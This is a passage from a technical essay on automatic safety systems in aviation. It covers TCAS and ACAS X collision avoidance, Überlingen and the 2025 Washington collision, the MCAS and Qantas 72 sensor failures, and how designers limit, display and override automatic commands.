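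These results suggest that the two methods suit different tasks. Blending suits a pilot who wants to fly along the edge of permitted airspace for minutes at a time, because a switch would repeatedly interrupt the flight with a full recovery. Near the ground, blending's early activation conflicts with the requirement not to interfere, since it would constantly affect a fighter pilot on a low-level mission. Keeping partial control also doesn't help an unconscious pilot. The VISTA flights used an imaginary floor thousands of feet up and a level turn as the backup manoeuvre, so they don't directly show whether blending would work as well as Auto GCAS's roll and pull-up above real mountains.

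## Advising or acting: avoiding other aircraft

Avoiding another aircraft differs from avoiding terrain because the other aircraft may be manoeuvring too. If two aircraft are about to collide at the same height, they are safe when one climbs and the other descends, but still in danger when both climb or both descend. A traffic system must therefore coordinate compatible manoeuvres for both aircraft within seconds, without any discussion between the crews, whereas a terrain system can work out an escape from the state of one aircraft.

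Ignoring a terrain warning endangers the people on board. Flying against a coordinated traffic advisory does too, and it can also keep the other crew's correct response from working.

### How TCAS coordinates two advisories

When a TCAS unit predicts a conflict, it compares a climb with a descent and, if possible, avoids a path that crosses the other aircraft's altitude. The two aircraft's units then coordinate through their transponders, without the pilots. The first unit sends its choice, and the other selects the opposite direction. If both choose the same direction at once, a fixed rule based on their transponder addresses makes one of them change.

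The two units coordinate only the direction of each aircraft's maneuver. Each unit uses its own prediction to issue any later instruction to climb or descend faster, so the two crews may receive it many seconds apart.

Protection also depends on the other aircraft's equipment, as NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) explains. If the other aircraft also has a working TCAS II, the two systems coordinate their resolution advisories. If it has only a transponder that reports altitude, TCAS can issue a resolution advisory to its own crew but has to treat the other aircraft as uncooperative. If the transponder does not report altitude, the crew gets a traffic advisory at most.

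### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing everyone on board both aircraft. Both had working TCAS II units and had been cruising at 36,000 feet on crossing paths under Zurich air traffic control. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute before the collision from the flight recorders and the Tupolev's TCAS memory.

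| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend; the Tupolev's pilot is already pushing the nose down |
| 34 | The 757's captain disconnects the autopilot and starts to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
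| 22 | The 757 receives "increase descent" |
| 13 | The 757's crew reports a TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear it |
| 8 | The Tupolev receives "increase climb" |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew had time and warning. They had been discussing the other aircraft for more than a minute and had seen its lights. When the advisory came, a copilot with no assigned duties on that flight pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb. The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller's second call seemed to confirm this, although he said the 757 was ahead to the right when it was ahead to the left.

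The controller was alone, working two radar screens and two radio frequencies while a delayed Airbus approached another airport. Technicians had taken the main telephone lines and the visual conflict alert out of service. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried eleven times to telephone him but could not get through. Once he saw the Tupolev descending, he thought he had solved the problem and turned back to the Airbus.

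The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Either set of instructions alone would probably have prevented the collision. BFU concluded that the controller's order came too late to preserve the required separation, but would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened. The Tupolev lost about 1,100 feet before impact, so if the 757 had stayed level, it would have passed well above the Tupolev. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart.

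TCAS can reverse an advisory when an encounter develops badly, but the version on these aircraft could do so only under four conditions:

- at least nine seconds had passed since the first advisory
- at least four seconds remained before the predicted collision
- the new direction promised more separation than the old one, and more than 100 feet
- the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction.

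The conditions prevented repeated reversals, which would have made pilots lose trust in the system. In this case, the two aircraft descended at nearly the same rate and stayed within 100 feet of each other in altitude, so TCAS never issued a reversal. Manufacturers have since refined the logic in version 7.1.

### Which instruction comes first

The rules in 2002 did not make clear what the Tupolev's crew should do. The procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) preserved the pilot's "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a traffic conflict. ICAO did warn against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, but in a volume devoted mainly to technical specifications. The Tupolev's flight manual prohibited opposite manoeuvres in one place, but in another ranked the controller's instructions among the most important means of avoiding a collision. The TCAS manufacturer's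 guide described the system as a backup to air traffic control, so a pilot could easily conclude that the controller came first.

In October 2002, BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow resolution advisories even if a controller gave a contrary instruction before, during or after them. ICAO changed its procedures to require this, except where compliance would endanger the aircraft. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation, similarly held when the investigation ended that advisories take precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding terrain.

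The change left the pilot with the authority to execute the manoeuvre but removed most of the freedom to choose it. BFU accepted that the pilot should have the final decision in principle, but argued that the pilot has no better basis for it than TCAS provides. This argument is convincing for the choice between climbing and descending, because the two TCAS units coordinate the directions only with each other, and neither the controller nor the pilots can get that information from the radar screen or the window in time.

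### Late, weak, absent and opposite responses

A pilot can fail to comply in several ways, and the consequences differ greatly. Suppose two aircraft are level at the same altitude and the advisory comes 35 seconds before closest approach. The expected response is to climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute, starting 5 seconds after the advisory. The table shows the resulting vertical separation, ignoring acceleration and any later advisories.

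| This pilot's response | Other aircraft follows its own advisory | Other aircraft stays level |
|---|---|---|
| As expected | 1,500 ft | 750 ft |
| Late: starts after 15 s | 1,250 ft | 500 ft |
| Weak: only 500 ft a minute | 1,000 ft | 250 ft |
| Absent | 750 ft | 0 ft |
| Opposite to the advisory | 0 ft | 750 ft |

When both aircraft have TCAS and coordinate, they can still stay apart if one crew responds slowly, gently or not at all, because the other crew's manoeuvre provides separation by itself. A manoeuvre opposite to the advisory uses up that separation. If the other aircraft stays level, the same opposite manoeuvre happens to avoid a collision in this example, while doing nothing causes one. The pilot can't rely on knowing which case applies, because the traffic display may not show whether the other aircraft is coordinating.

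A single compliance rate is therefore a poor guide for a designer. An earlier alert or a faster way to carry out the manoeuvre may help if 20 per cent of pilots respond late. But if even 2 per cent fly the opposite way, the designer has to find out why, and a quicker response would make some of those encounters worse. Designers can use radar records to sort responses into these classes, but they need other evidence to tell whether the pilot had seen the traffic, was obeying a controller or had misread the display.

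The flight recorders from the Überlingen collision show how each aircraft responded to its TCAS advisory. The Tupolev did the opposite of what was advised. The 757's captain responded promptly but gently. He disconnected the autopilot within about two seconds, but his push changed the vertical load by only about 0.1 g, compared with the 0.25 g that TCAS assumes. The aircraft took 12 seconds to reach a descent rate of 1,500 feet a minute. If the rate built up steadily, the aircraft had descended about 150 feet when the "increase descent" advisory sounded. With the response TCAS assumes, it would have descended about 190 feet by then, even after a five-second delay.

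The BFU judged that the 757's crew had reacted correctly, and the captain was briefly doing two people's work because his copilot had gone to the lavatory. Still, the 757's tail struck the Tupolev's wing and fuselage, so 40 feet might have mattered. Two crews are too few to show how often pilots respond in either way, but timing only the start of the response would have missed the problem, as at Cali.

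### Four ways to carry out the manoeuvre

Designers can leave the whole manoeuvre to the pilot or transfer its execution to the aircraft.

| Design | Who starts the manoeuvre | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice flown by hand | Pilot | Pilot |
| Advisory coupled to the autopilot | Autopilot, when the advisory comes | Crew, at any time |
| Automatic execution on an uncrewed aircraft | Aircraft | Remote pilot, while the link works |
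| Automatic air collision avoidance on a fighter | Aircraft, at the last moment | Pilot, by overriding it |

**Advisories flown by hand** have by far the longest service record. In the Boeing procedure that the 757's operator used, the pilot disconnects the autopilot, adjusts pitch until the aircraft is just outside the red range on the display, and sets the thrust. The other pilot monitors the manoeuvre and looks for the traffic. This procedure removes automation just when the workload rises, but it lets the pilot consider the advisory together with other facts, such as a stall warning or high ground.

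**Coupling the advisory to the autopilot**, as Airbus does, means the pilot doesn't have to disconnect the autopilot to respond, and makes the delay and strength of the response more predictable. The 2011 Toulouse trial measured a delay of no more than four seconds. Coupling would correct the late, weak and absent responses in the table above. It would also correct an opposite response if the crew left it engaged, because they would have to act deliberately to depart from the advisory. A crew as convinced as the Tupolev's could still have disconnected it, so the rule that gives advisories precedence is as necessary with coupling as in manual flight.

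An uncrewed aircraft has nobody on board to fly an advisory. ACAS Xu, the uncrewed version of ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS, therefore allows the aircraft to carry out its own avoidance manoeuvre. The remote pilot may be able to intervene if the link is fast enough. Tabassum and Bai's simulations support giving an onboard system this role, but they tested how to share control rather than how to coordinate with a crewed airliner. The need to coordinate limits designers here too, because an uncrewed aircraft must choose manoeuvres that fit the advisory a human crew is receiving, even if it could turn or accelerate more effectively by itself.

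**Automatic air collision avoidance on fighters** applies the principle of Auto GCAS to avoiding other aircraft. Each fighter predicts an escape manoeuvre and shares it by data link, and the systems adjust the manoeuvres so that the predicted paths stay apart. They act only when waiting longer would leave no adequate escape, because fighter pilots routinely fly in close formation and pass near each other in mock combat, and an airliner's alert times would interrupt them constantly.

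Fighters can wait longer than airliners before avoiding another aircraft because they can manoeuvre harder. A fighter that pulls 5 g from level flight moves about 250 feet off its original path in two seconds, while an airliner following a standard advisory takes about eleven and a half seconds to move as far. By the time a fighter has to act, a warning would come too late for the pilot to respond. Automatic air collision avoidance does not have Auto GCAS's record of credited saves, and its task is harder because a lost message or an unequipped aircraft can disrupt a plan that depends on both aircraft.

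### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

TCAS follows hand-written rules with fixed thresholds for time and distance, whereas ACAS X derives its advisories from a probabilistic model of how encounters develop. Each state in the model describes the aircraft's relative height, their vertical speeds, the time to closest approach and the advisory already in force. For each state and possible advisory, the model gives the probability of every state that could follow a moment later, allowing for unexpected manoeuvres by the other aircraft and for the pilot's response.

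Designers then assign costs. A collision costs a great deal, an advisory costs a little, and strengthening or reversing an advisory adds some more. The expected cost *J* of advisory *a* in state *s* is:

*J*(*s*, *a*) = *C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × min *J*(*s*′, *a*′)

*C* is the immediate cost, *P* is the probability of moving to the next state *s*′, and the last term is the lowest expected cost from *s*′. The sum runs over all possible next states. Before the system flies, a computer calculates the cost of every advisory in every state. It starts at closest approach, where it is clear whether the aircraft have collided, and works backwards one step at a time. In flight, the equipment estimates the current state, weights the stored costs by its uncertainty about that state, and selects the option with the lowest resulting cost, which is usually to issue no advisory.

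A simplified example with invented figures shows how the calculation sets the timing of an advisory. A collision carries a penalty of 1,000 points and an advisory a penalty of 1. If the system issues an advisory now, a 0.1 per cent risk of collision remains, so the expected penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. If it waits a few seconds, the threat may disappear, in which case there is no penalty. If the threat persists, the system has to issue the advisory late, with a 1 per cent risk of collision and an expected penalty of 1 + 10 = 11. Waiting has the lower expected penalty as long as the chance that the threat persists is below 2/11, or about 18 per cent.

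Suppose an autopilot flies the advisory, and its quicker response cuts the risk after a late advisory to 0.2 per cent. The penalty for a late advisory then falls to 3, and waiting has the lower expected penalty as long as the chance that the threat persists is below 67 per cent. Flying advisories automatically could reduce unnecessary advisories as well as late responses. But the reduction in unnecessary advisories requires a table computed for the autopilot's response, and that table would be dangerous if the pilot had switched off the autopilot's coupling to the advisories.

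The NTSB describes the ACAS X models as based on machine learning, but the system does not learn during flight. ACAS X uses better data than TCAS. Many aircraft now broadcast their satellite-derived position and velocity at least once a second, through a system called ADS-B. ACAS X combines these broadcasts with transponder replies. It also uses the replies to check whether a broadcast is genuine, and can work without the broadcast if it isn't.

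FAA studies cited by the NTSB found that ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, improved safety by 20 per cent and issued 65 per cent fewer alerts. The safety figure comes from simulations that ran both systems through encounters drawn from real traffic, so it depends on how well those encounters and the assumed pilot responses match future flying. The industry finished the ACAS Xa standard in 2018, but European rules did not recognise it until March 2025, and Boeing and Airbus would not fit equipment they could not certify in Europe. When the NTSB adopted its report in January 2026, nobody had deployed an operational system, so the safety figure had not been tested in airline service.

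### Close to the ground: the Washington collision

Better coordination and automatic execution don't help if the system issues no resolution advisory. On 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a CRJ700 regional jet collided about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. The jet had TCAS II, and its crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision but no resolution advisory, because the jet was too low. TCAS worked as designed, according to NTSB's *Airplane Systems Presentation* (2026).

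TCAS issues no resolution advisories below 900 feet above the ground in a descent or below 1,100 feet in a climb. An airliner on a normal three-degree approach at 130 knots descends at about 700 feet a minute, so it gets no resolution advisories for more than the last 75 seconds of its flight. Below 400 feet in a descent, TCAS also stops announcing traffic advisories aloud and displays them only as text.

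Designers chose these heights to prevent nuisance alerts, because at the time aircraft waiting on the ground to depart could trigger advisories in aircraft about to land. Modern transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which would remove many of those alerts and, with them, part of the technical justification for this limit on the system's authority. The NTSB found that nobody had ever adjusted the heights.

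A traffic advisory is a poor substitute for a resolution advisory. Under ICAO's procedures, pilots should not manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, yet below 900 feet in a descent it is the last alert they will get from TCAS. The spoken alert is only "Traffic, traffic", so the pilots must look down at the display to locate the other aircraft, then search for it outside. TCAS can't measure bearing accurately enough to show which way the other aircraft is heading.

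An advisory could still have had some effect in the time available. If an airliner descending at 700 feet a minute received a climb advisory 15 seconds before closest approach, and its pilot responded as TCAS assumes, it would be about 280 feet higher at closest approach than if it had kept descending. This general calculation doesn't establish that the Washington jet would have avoided the collision. Each unnecessary advisory at that height would also force a crew to abandon a landing in crowded airspace, which carries its own risk of conflict with other aircraft.

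The helicopter had no integrated traffic alerting system, so its crew relied mainly on sight. According to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*, they were wearing night vision goggles, believed they could see the jet, and were flying above the published altitude of their route. A blocked transmission kept them from hearing part of an instruction to pass behind the jet. The investigators thought ACAS Xa and its helicopter version, ACAS Xr, could have significantly reduced the risk of a collision.

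ACAS Xr may keep alerting down to 100 or 200 feet, but its standard is still a draft and no hardware exists. If ACAS Xa keeps today's height limits for airliners, it could have helped the jet's crew only through its traffic advisories. Moving to ACAS X and lowering the height limits are therefore separate decisions, and designers should test how lower limits affect landings as well as collisions.

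AVweb's *NTSB DCA midair collision was preventable* reports that the NTSB's probable cause was a helicopter route close to a runway approach path without procedures to reduce the danger, together with the failure of several organisations to deal with known risks, rather than the absence of collision avoidance at low height. That absence mattered because a collision avoidance system is a last defence and every earlier defence had failed, as had happened at Überlingen.

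### Objections to automatic manoeuvres

Pilots' first concern is unnecessary manoeuvres. An aircraft climbing quickly toward a level 1,000 feet below another can trigger an advisory in the aircraft above, even though the climbing aircraft's crew intends to level off. Advisories are also frequent when pilots keep apart by sight, because TCAS does not allow for the smaller distances they accept. The NTSB notes that pilots and controllers often regard these alerts as a nuisance. If the autopilot flies the advisory, it will manoeuvre even when the alert is needless. Designers address this by predicting threats better, as ACAS X does, and by having the autopilot keep the manoeuvre small, whereas a startled pilot might pull much harder.

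Pilots also want to keep the right to judge for themselves, as IFALPA's request for a choice between coupling and manual flight shows. The Airbus design gives them that choice. The case for judgement is strongest when a pilot can see the other aircraft and knows that the advisory is unnecessary, but pilots can misjudge what they see. The Tupolev's crew had the 757 in sight, and its navigator expected it to pass beneath them. The Black Hawk's crew also believed that they could see the aircraft they hit. A pilot who sees a light at night cannot tell from that alone how far away it is or where it will be in 20 seconds. Sight is a stronger reason to decline a manoeuvre in daylight, at a low closing speed and with one aircraft nearby, but even then it does not justify flying opposite to the advisory.

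An aircraft that follows an advisory leaves its cleared altitude without the controller's knowledge. Under ICAO's rules, a controller stops being responsible for separating an aircraft once it departs from its clearance to follow an advisory, and must not try to change its path once the pilot has reported the manoeuvre. At Überlingen, that report came 23 seconds after the advisory, partly because the frequency was busy, and the controller missed it. This problem is the same whether the pilot or the automation flies the manoeuvre. BFU recommended that aircraft send their advisories to controllers automatically. A controller who sees the advisory on the radar screen can avoid contradicting it and move third aircraft out of the way.

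A further objection is that an airliner normally carries one TCAS unit with no backup, and the rules in force in 2002 allowed it to fly for up to ten days with that unit out of order. This was acceptable when TCAS only gave advice, because a failed unit left the crew no worse off than before TCAS existed. If the autopilot follows the advisories, however, it will also follow wrong ones. The crew can disconnect it, but they have only a few seconds to recognise the error, and that shortage of time is why designers automated the response.

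## Limiting the harm when the automatic function is wrong

An automatic function can work exactly as designed and still endanger the aircraft if its inputs are false. To judge how much harm a false input could do, a designer can trace what the computer determines from it, what the computer then commands, what the crew can see of this, and what they can do to stop it.

### MCAS and a single sensor

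The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and the housings of these larger engines tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack (the angle at which air meets the wing). The wing stalls if this angle becomes too large. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowers the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS works only when the flaps are up and a pilot is flying by hand.

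On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea about 12 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's KNKT found that the left angle-of-attack sensor, which engineers had fitted the day before, read about 21 degrees too high. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019 after a similar false reading, and the two accidents killed 346 people.

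The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. The computer calculated from the left sensor's reading that the wing was close to stalling. Once the flaps were up, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose down for about ten seconds. The captain pulled back on the control column, then used its electric trim switches to move the stabiliser back. Using the switches also reset MCAS, which commanded the nose down again if the sensor still read high five seconds later.

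A brief correction could therefore do more harm than no correction. The function would issue only one command unless the pilot used the trim switches, and after a brief trim it would issue a second, starting from a stabiliser that was already out of position. The first activation moved the stabiliser from 6.1 to 3.8 units on the cockpit scale, where one unit is one degree and a lower number means more nose-down. The captain's five seconds of trimming brought it back only to 4.7.

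The crew had many warnings but little information that pointed to MCAS. The false reading set off the captain's stick shaker at lift-off and made the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagree. Boeing had left MCAS out of the manuals and the training. A message that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed should have appeared on every 737 MAX, but a software error made it work only with an optional display, which Lion Air and about 80 per cent of airlines had not bought. Boeing discovered the error in 2017 and decided that it did not affect safety.

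Pulling the column back normally stops automatic nose-down trim on a 737, but Boeing had disabled this feature for times when MCAS was active. Two cutout switches beside the thrust levers would have stopped MCAS completely. However, the checklist that tells pilots to use them is for a runaway stabiliser, which moves continuously, whereas MCAS kept stopping and starting.

The captain controlled the aircraft's altitude for several minutes by repeatedly trimming the nose up. He then handed control to the first officer without explaining how much trimming the aircraft needed. The next activation moved the stabiliser from 5.4 to 3.4 units, and the first officer restored only 0.2 units. The pull on the column eventually reached 103 pounds, above the 75 pounds that the regulations allow, and the aircraft still descended.

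### What Boeing assumed and what the pilots did

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would correct an unwanted activation. The crew that flew the same aircraft the night before faced the same fault and landed safely, so KNKT could compare this assumption with how two crews behaved.

| | Boeing's assumption | Accident flight | Previous flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First response | Within 3 s | Under 2 s, by pulling the column | 2–3 s, by pulling the column |
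| Electric trim | Promptly removes the force on the column | After 10 s, then 8 s; often too little | Repeated, but not always enough |
| Cutout switches | Available but not needed | Not used | Used after 3 min 40 s and 12 activations |

Both crews began to respond within the three seconds or close to it. But they responded to the heavy column, which they could feel, and the assessment depended on them responding to the stabiliser. Similarly, the pilot at Cali pulled up at once but left the speed brakes extended.

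The three-second figure was also not evidence that an airline crew would respond that soon. FAA guidance on autopilot failures, which KNKT cites, allows at least one second for recognition and, in a climb, at least three more before the pilot starts to recover. The guidance sets these minimum delays for tests so that a test pilot who knows what is coming doesn't respond unrealistically fast.

Boeing tested an unwanted activation in a simulator, but only up to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement, the original limit. It later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed and did not repeat the test. The simulation also left out the false sensor reading and the stick shaker and conflicting displays that it would have caused. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed pilots would fully trim out each one.

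Because Boeing assumed that pilots would cope with an unwanted activation in normal flight, it classed this failure as "major", a category for failures that reduce control or add to the crew's workload. That class did not require a detailed analysis of single failures, which KNKT believes could have revealed the dependence on one sensor.

KNKT argues that the more severe class, "hazardous", would have been right and would have required a failure rate below one in ten million hours. It estimates the sensor's actual failure rate at one in a million hours, but bases this on a single failure in a young fleet. It also reports 25 stick-shaker activations, mostly caused by failed angle sensors, in more than 240 million hours of 737 flying, or about one per ten million hours, which is close to the limit. A designer relying on this longer record might have kept the single sensor even in the stricter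 class, so a reliability figure is not a substitute for working out what one false reading would do.

### Qantas flight 72 and a gap in the voting

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data inertial reference units began sending false values to other systems. These units measure the aircraft's motion and the air around it. Two minutes later, the flight control computers pitched the nose down. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the report of the Australian investigation, found that the computers compared three independent angle-of-attack values, but false data still got through.

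Normally the computers used the average of the first and second values. If either differed greatly from the other two values, the computers used a memorised value for 1.2 seconds instead. This removed isolated spikes but failed when two came 1.2 seconds apart, apparently because the second arrived just as the computers stopped using the memorised value.

Suppose the true angle of attack is 2 degrees and one of three units reports 50. Averaging a good value with the bad one gives 26 degrees, far beyond the stall. The middle of the three values is still 2 degrees, however large the spike, because one bad value cannot push the middle value outside the range of the two good ones.

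The nose-down command lasted less than two seconds. The aircraft reached 8.4 degrees nose down, lost 650 feet and threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later.

The crew had seen the autopilot disconnect and had received many warnings, most of them false, but the faulty unit labelled its air data as valid. Disconnecting the autopilot did not disconnect the flight control computers, which on this type are between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces. No override could have prevented the first injuries, because the command lasted less than the three seconds Boeing assumed pilots would take to respond to MCAS. The unit kept malfunctioning until someone shut it down, so a crew who knew which unit to switch off could have removed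 the false data in the two minutes before the command. Airbus later issued procedures for this failure.

The ATSB considered a worse outcome very unlikely. The upset was the only one of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours, a rate within the certification limit for a hazardous failure, but Airbus still redesigned the calculation. Airbus had missed the flaw in its reviews, simulations and tests in the early 1990s, so a designer should test a voting scheme with repeated and oddly timed faults as well as with a single clean failure.

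### Nagoya and a change of intention

In Inagaki's account of the 1994 Nagoya accident, the false input came from the pilot rather than a faulty sensor. He unintentionally selected a go-around, which the autopilot's logic could only treat as a command to climb, so the autopilot opposed his attempt to land.

The pilot and the autopilot were each correcting a disturbance caused by the other, so every correction provoked a stronger one. Opposing inputs also partly cancel out, so the aircraft's path can look fairly steady while the controls move further apart. The pilot felt only that the aircraft would not descend smoothly. He was using the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the stabiliser, while the autopilot moved the stabiliser itself. On the 737 MAX, too, the elevators alone were eventually not enough to counter a badly positioned stabiliser.

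The pilot knew that the autopilot was in go-around mode, so a clearer display of the mode would not have been enough. He could have cancelled the mode, but only by a particular procedure that did not include pushing the column, which is what a pilot naturally does to descend.

### Whether these functions had to be fast

KNKT gives two reasons for MCAS. Certification rules did not allow the controls to become lighter as the aircraft approached a stall, and Boeing wanted the aircraft to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training. Neither reason is that pilots were too slow. MCAS moved the stabiliser at about 0.27 degrees a second, so a full 2.5-degree command took more than nine seconds. A pilot can push a column forward much faster than that, and the stick shaker already warned of a stall. The purpose of MCAS justified letting it change how the controls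 felt, but not giving it enough authority to overpower the pilot.

Pilots routinely fly go-arounds by hand, so the autopilot at Nagoya saved no vital time by continuing one after the pilot had firmly opposed it for several seconds.

The case for acting quickly is stronger for the A330's computers, because a gust or an abrupt manoeuvre can raise the angle of attack before a pilot responds. But a computer can compare three values in a fraction of a second, so checking the danger properly would have taken almost no time.

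### Why designers cannot assume a prompt correction

When a function does exist because pilots are too slow, its designer may still be tempted to write that the pilot will correct it if it goes wrong. Two different times are involved:

- The function is justified if the time before the danger becomes unavoidable is shorter than the time the pilot needs to respond.
- The pilot is a credible safeguard if the time before a false activation does serious harm is longer than the time the pilot needs to recognise the error and stop it.

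A pilot may be too slow to avoid the ground but have ample time to cancel a needless pull-up at a safe height. The argument for relying on the pilot to correct the function becomes circular when the designer has not separately estimated whether the pilot can do so in time. If a false command causes harm as quickly as the original danger would have, a pilot who could correct it in time could also have avoided the danger without the function.

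A pilot usually needs longer to correct a false activation than to respond to the original danger, because the pilot must also recognize that the function is wrong, and a false activation looks much like a correct one at first. Suppose a pilot needs five seconds to respond to a danger but has only three, so the designer automates the response. If a false activation also does its harm in three seconds, the pilot's correction comes at least two seconds too late.

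A panel at the European aviation safety agency, EASA, reached a similar view by expert judgement. As the Flight Safety Foundation reported in 2012, the panel reviewed more than 100 problems between crews and automation. Its highest-priority problems included unexpected situations that require pilots to override automation, because these are hard to understand, cause surprise and suddenly increase the workload. The panel thought European aviation was well defended as long as operators and manufacturers applied the existing rules and good practice. Even so, six years before the Lion Air accident, it proposed reviewing the regulations' assumptions about whether crews can take appropriate action.

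A designer who counts on the pilot to correct the function's error has to slow the harm enough to give the pilot time to act, and show this with ordinary crews who don't expect the fault. Otherwise, the function has to be very unlikely to act on false information and unable to do much damage if it does.

### Comparing sensors

The table shows how extra sensors change the risk. It assumes, for illustration, that each sensor has a one-in-a-million chance per hour of starting to read falsely high, and that the sensors fail independently.

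| Arrangement | False activation, per hour | Function switches off, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in a million | Never |
| Two sensors that must agree | 1 in a trillion | 2 in a million |
| Three sensors, middle value used | 3 in a trillion | Not after one failure |

When a function relies on two sensors and they disagree, the disagreement does not show which one is right, so the function has to stop. It is therefore unavailable about twice as often as a single sensor fails, which is acceptable only if the crew can fly safely without it. The redesigned MCAS, which the FAA approved in 2020, stays off when its two sensors disagree. A function that the aircraft cannot do without needs a third sensor, which adds weight, wiring and maintenance.

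The tiny probabilities hold only if the failures are independent. KNKT concluded that a repair company had most likely miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor, possibly because a switch on its test equipment was in the wrong position. The company had no written instructions for using the equipment. Each sensor contains two measuring elements, one for the stall warning and one for the unit that supplies MCAS, and the wrong switch setting could give both the same error. Two signals from that sensor would have agreed but both been wrong, and the same could happen with two sensors repaired on the same bench.

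A designer must also decide how large a disagreement to tolerate and for how long. A strict comparison will disable the function over harmless differences, while a loose one will let false commands through. The missing message on the 737 MAX required a difference of 10 degrees for 10 seconds. If a sensor had failed suddenly in manual flight, MCAS could have completed a full command before the message appeared. On the Lion Air flight, however, the sensors disagreed from the takeoff roll, more than two minutes before MCAS first activated, so even this slow comparison could have kept it off.

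### Limiting the command

A limit on each command does little if the commands can add up. KNKT puts the stabiliser's greatest nose-down movement at 4.2 degrees. If each activation moves it by *L* degrees and the pilot then restores *c* degrees, the number of cycles needed to reach the stop is:

1 + (4.2 − *L*) / (*L* − *c*), rounded up

The first activation counts in full because the pilot corrects it only afterwards. With *L* at 2.5 degrees, the stabiliser reaches the stop on the second cycle if the pilot only taps the trim switch, and on the fifth if the pilot restores 2 degrees each time. With the original limit of 0.6 degrees, a pilot who only taps the switch would have had seven cycles. Limiting the total movement to 0.6 degrees would have kept the stabiliser from ever reaching the stop.

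A limit that is too small can make a function useless. Boeing raised the original limit on MCAS because flight tests showed that the system needed more stabilizer movement at low speed. The redesigned version gives one command each time the angle of attack becomes too high. This prevents commands from slowly accumulating, but if a pilot mistakenly trims away a correct command, MCAS will not repeat it during the same event. A limit on duration suits a function that adjusts handling much better than one that performs an escape maneuver, because the aircraft may still hit the ground if a pull-up stops halfway.

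A short command can still be violent, as it was for the passengers on the A330. People without seat belts leave their seats when an aircraft accelerates downward faster than gravity would pull them. A designer could therefore limit how sharply the nose may drop as well as how long the command lasts. Limiting the drop would slow recovery from a real stall, so the limit has to be based on the height and time that a real recovery needs.

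### Showing the crew what is happening

An announcement helps most if it names the function, the action and the source of the data, for example "nose-down trim because of a high reading from the left sensor". The Lion Air pilots could have seen the trim wheel turning beside them, but another 737 function routinely turns it too, and the noise of the stick shaker may have masked the sound of the wheel. At Nagoya, it would have helped to announce that the autopilot was opposing the pilot's push.

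Each new message adds to the alerts that a crew must sort through. One bad sensor on the 737 MAX and one bad unit on the A330 each produced many alerts, and the EASA panel warned that crews may spend too long looking for the cause of an alarm. Designers can reduce the number by hiding alerts that result from a fault already displayed. But software that hides false alerts may also hide a true one, and it needs its own testing. Designers can also easily rely on an alert that the aircraft does not give, as happened with the sensor-disagreement message.

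### Overrides and the disoriented pilot

A surprised pilot's first reaction should stop a false command or at least overpower it. The cutout switches on the 737 MAX worked, but they were a poor override because the pilot first had to identify the fault and remember a checklist. If an input only pauses the function, as the trim switches did, the function should not issue another full command when it resumes.

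The designers disabled the column's usual effect because MCAS had to keep working while a pilot was pulling the nose up toward a stall. But a pilot would also naturally pull back in response to a false activation. These two cases could be distinguished with a second sensor, but not by any setting of the column switch. Designers can justify more resistance to the pilot when they have stronger evidence that the danger is real.

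Overrides that are too easy to trigger can also be dangerous. A pilot flying in cloud may mistake acceleration for the nose rising and push the aircraft toward the ground. If an automatic recovery is correctly raising the nose, an override that responds to any push lets the pilot defeat it. The Auto GCAS test team encountered this problem even with very brief overrides, and chose to require a deliberate switch action or a strong push to cancel a recovery.

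Requiring a pilot to hold an opposing force for one second would also filter out brief, startled movements. In a false MCAS activation, the extra second would have allowed only about a quarter of a degree more stabiliser movement. For a fighter in close formation, one second could be too long, since a false 5 g pull-up moves the aircraft about 60 feet off its path in that time. Neither a longer delay nor a higher force requirement will stop a disoriented pilot who is convinced of being right and keeps pushing. Hard protection would stop that pilot, but it would also leave an alert pilot unable to counter a false recovery. The designer has to estimate which of the two cases is more common and more harmful for each function.

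### What happens after the function stops

Stopping a false command does not reverse the changes it has already made. MCAS was designed to return the stabiliser to its original position once the angle of attack fell, but a sensor stuck 21 degrees too high never registered that fall. The conditions for starting and ending the command both depended on the same faulty input. A time limit or a second source of data avoids this problem but may end a correct intervention early.

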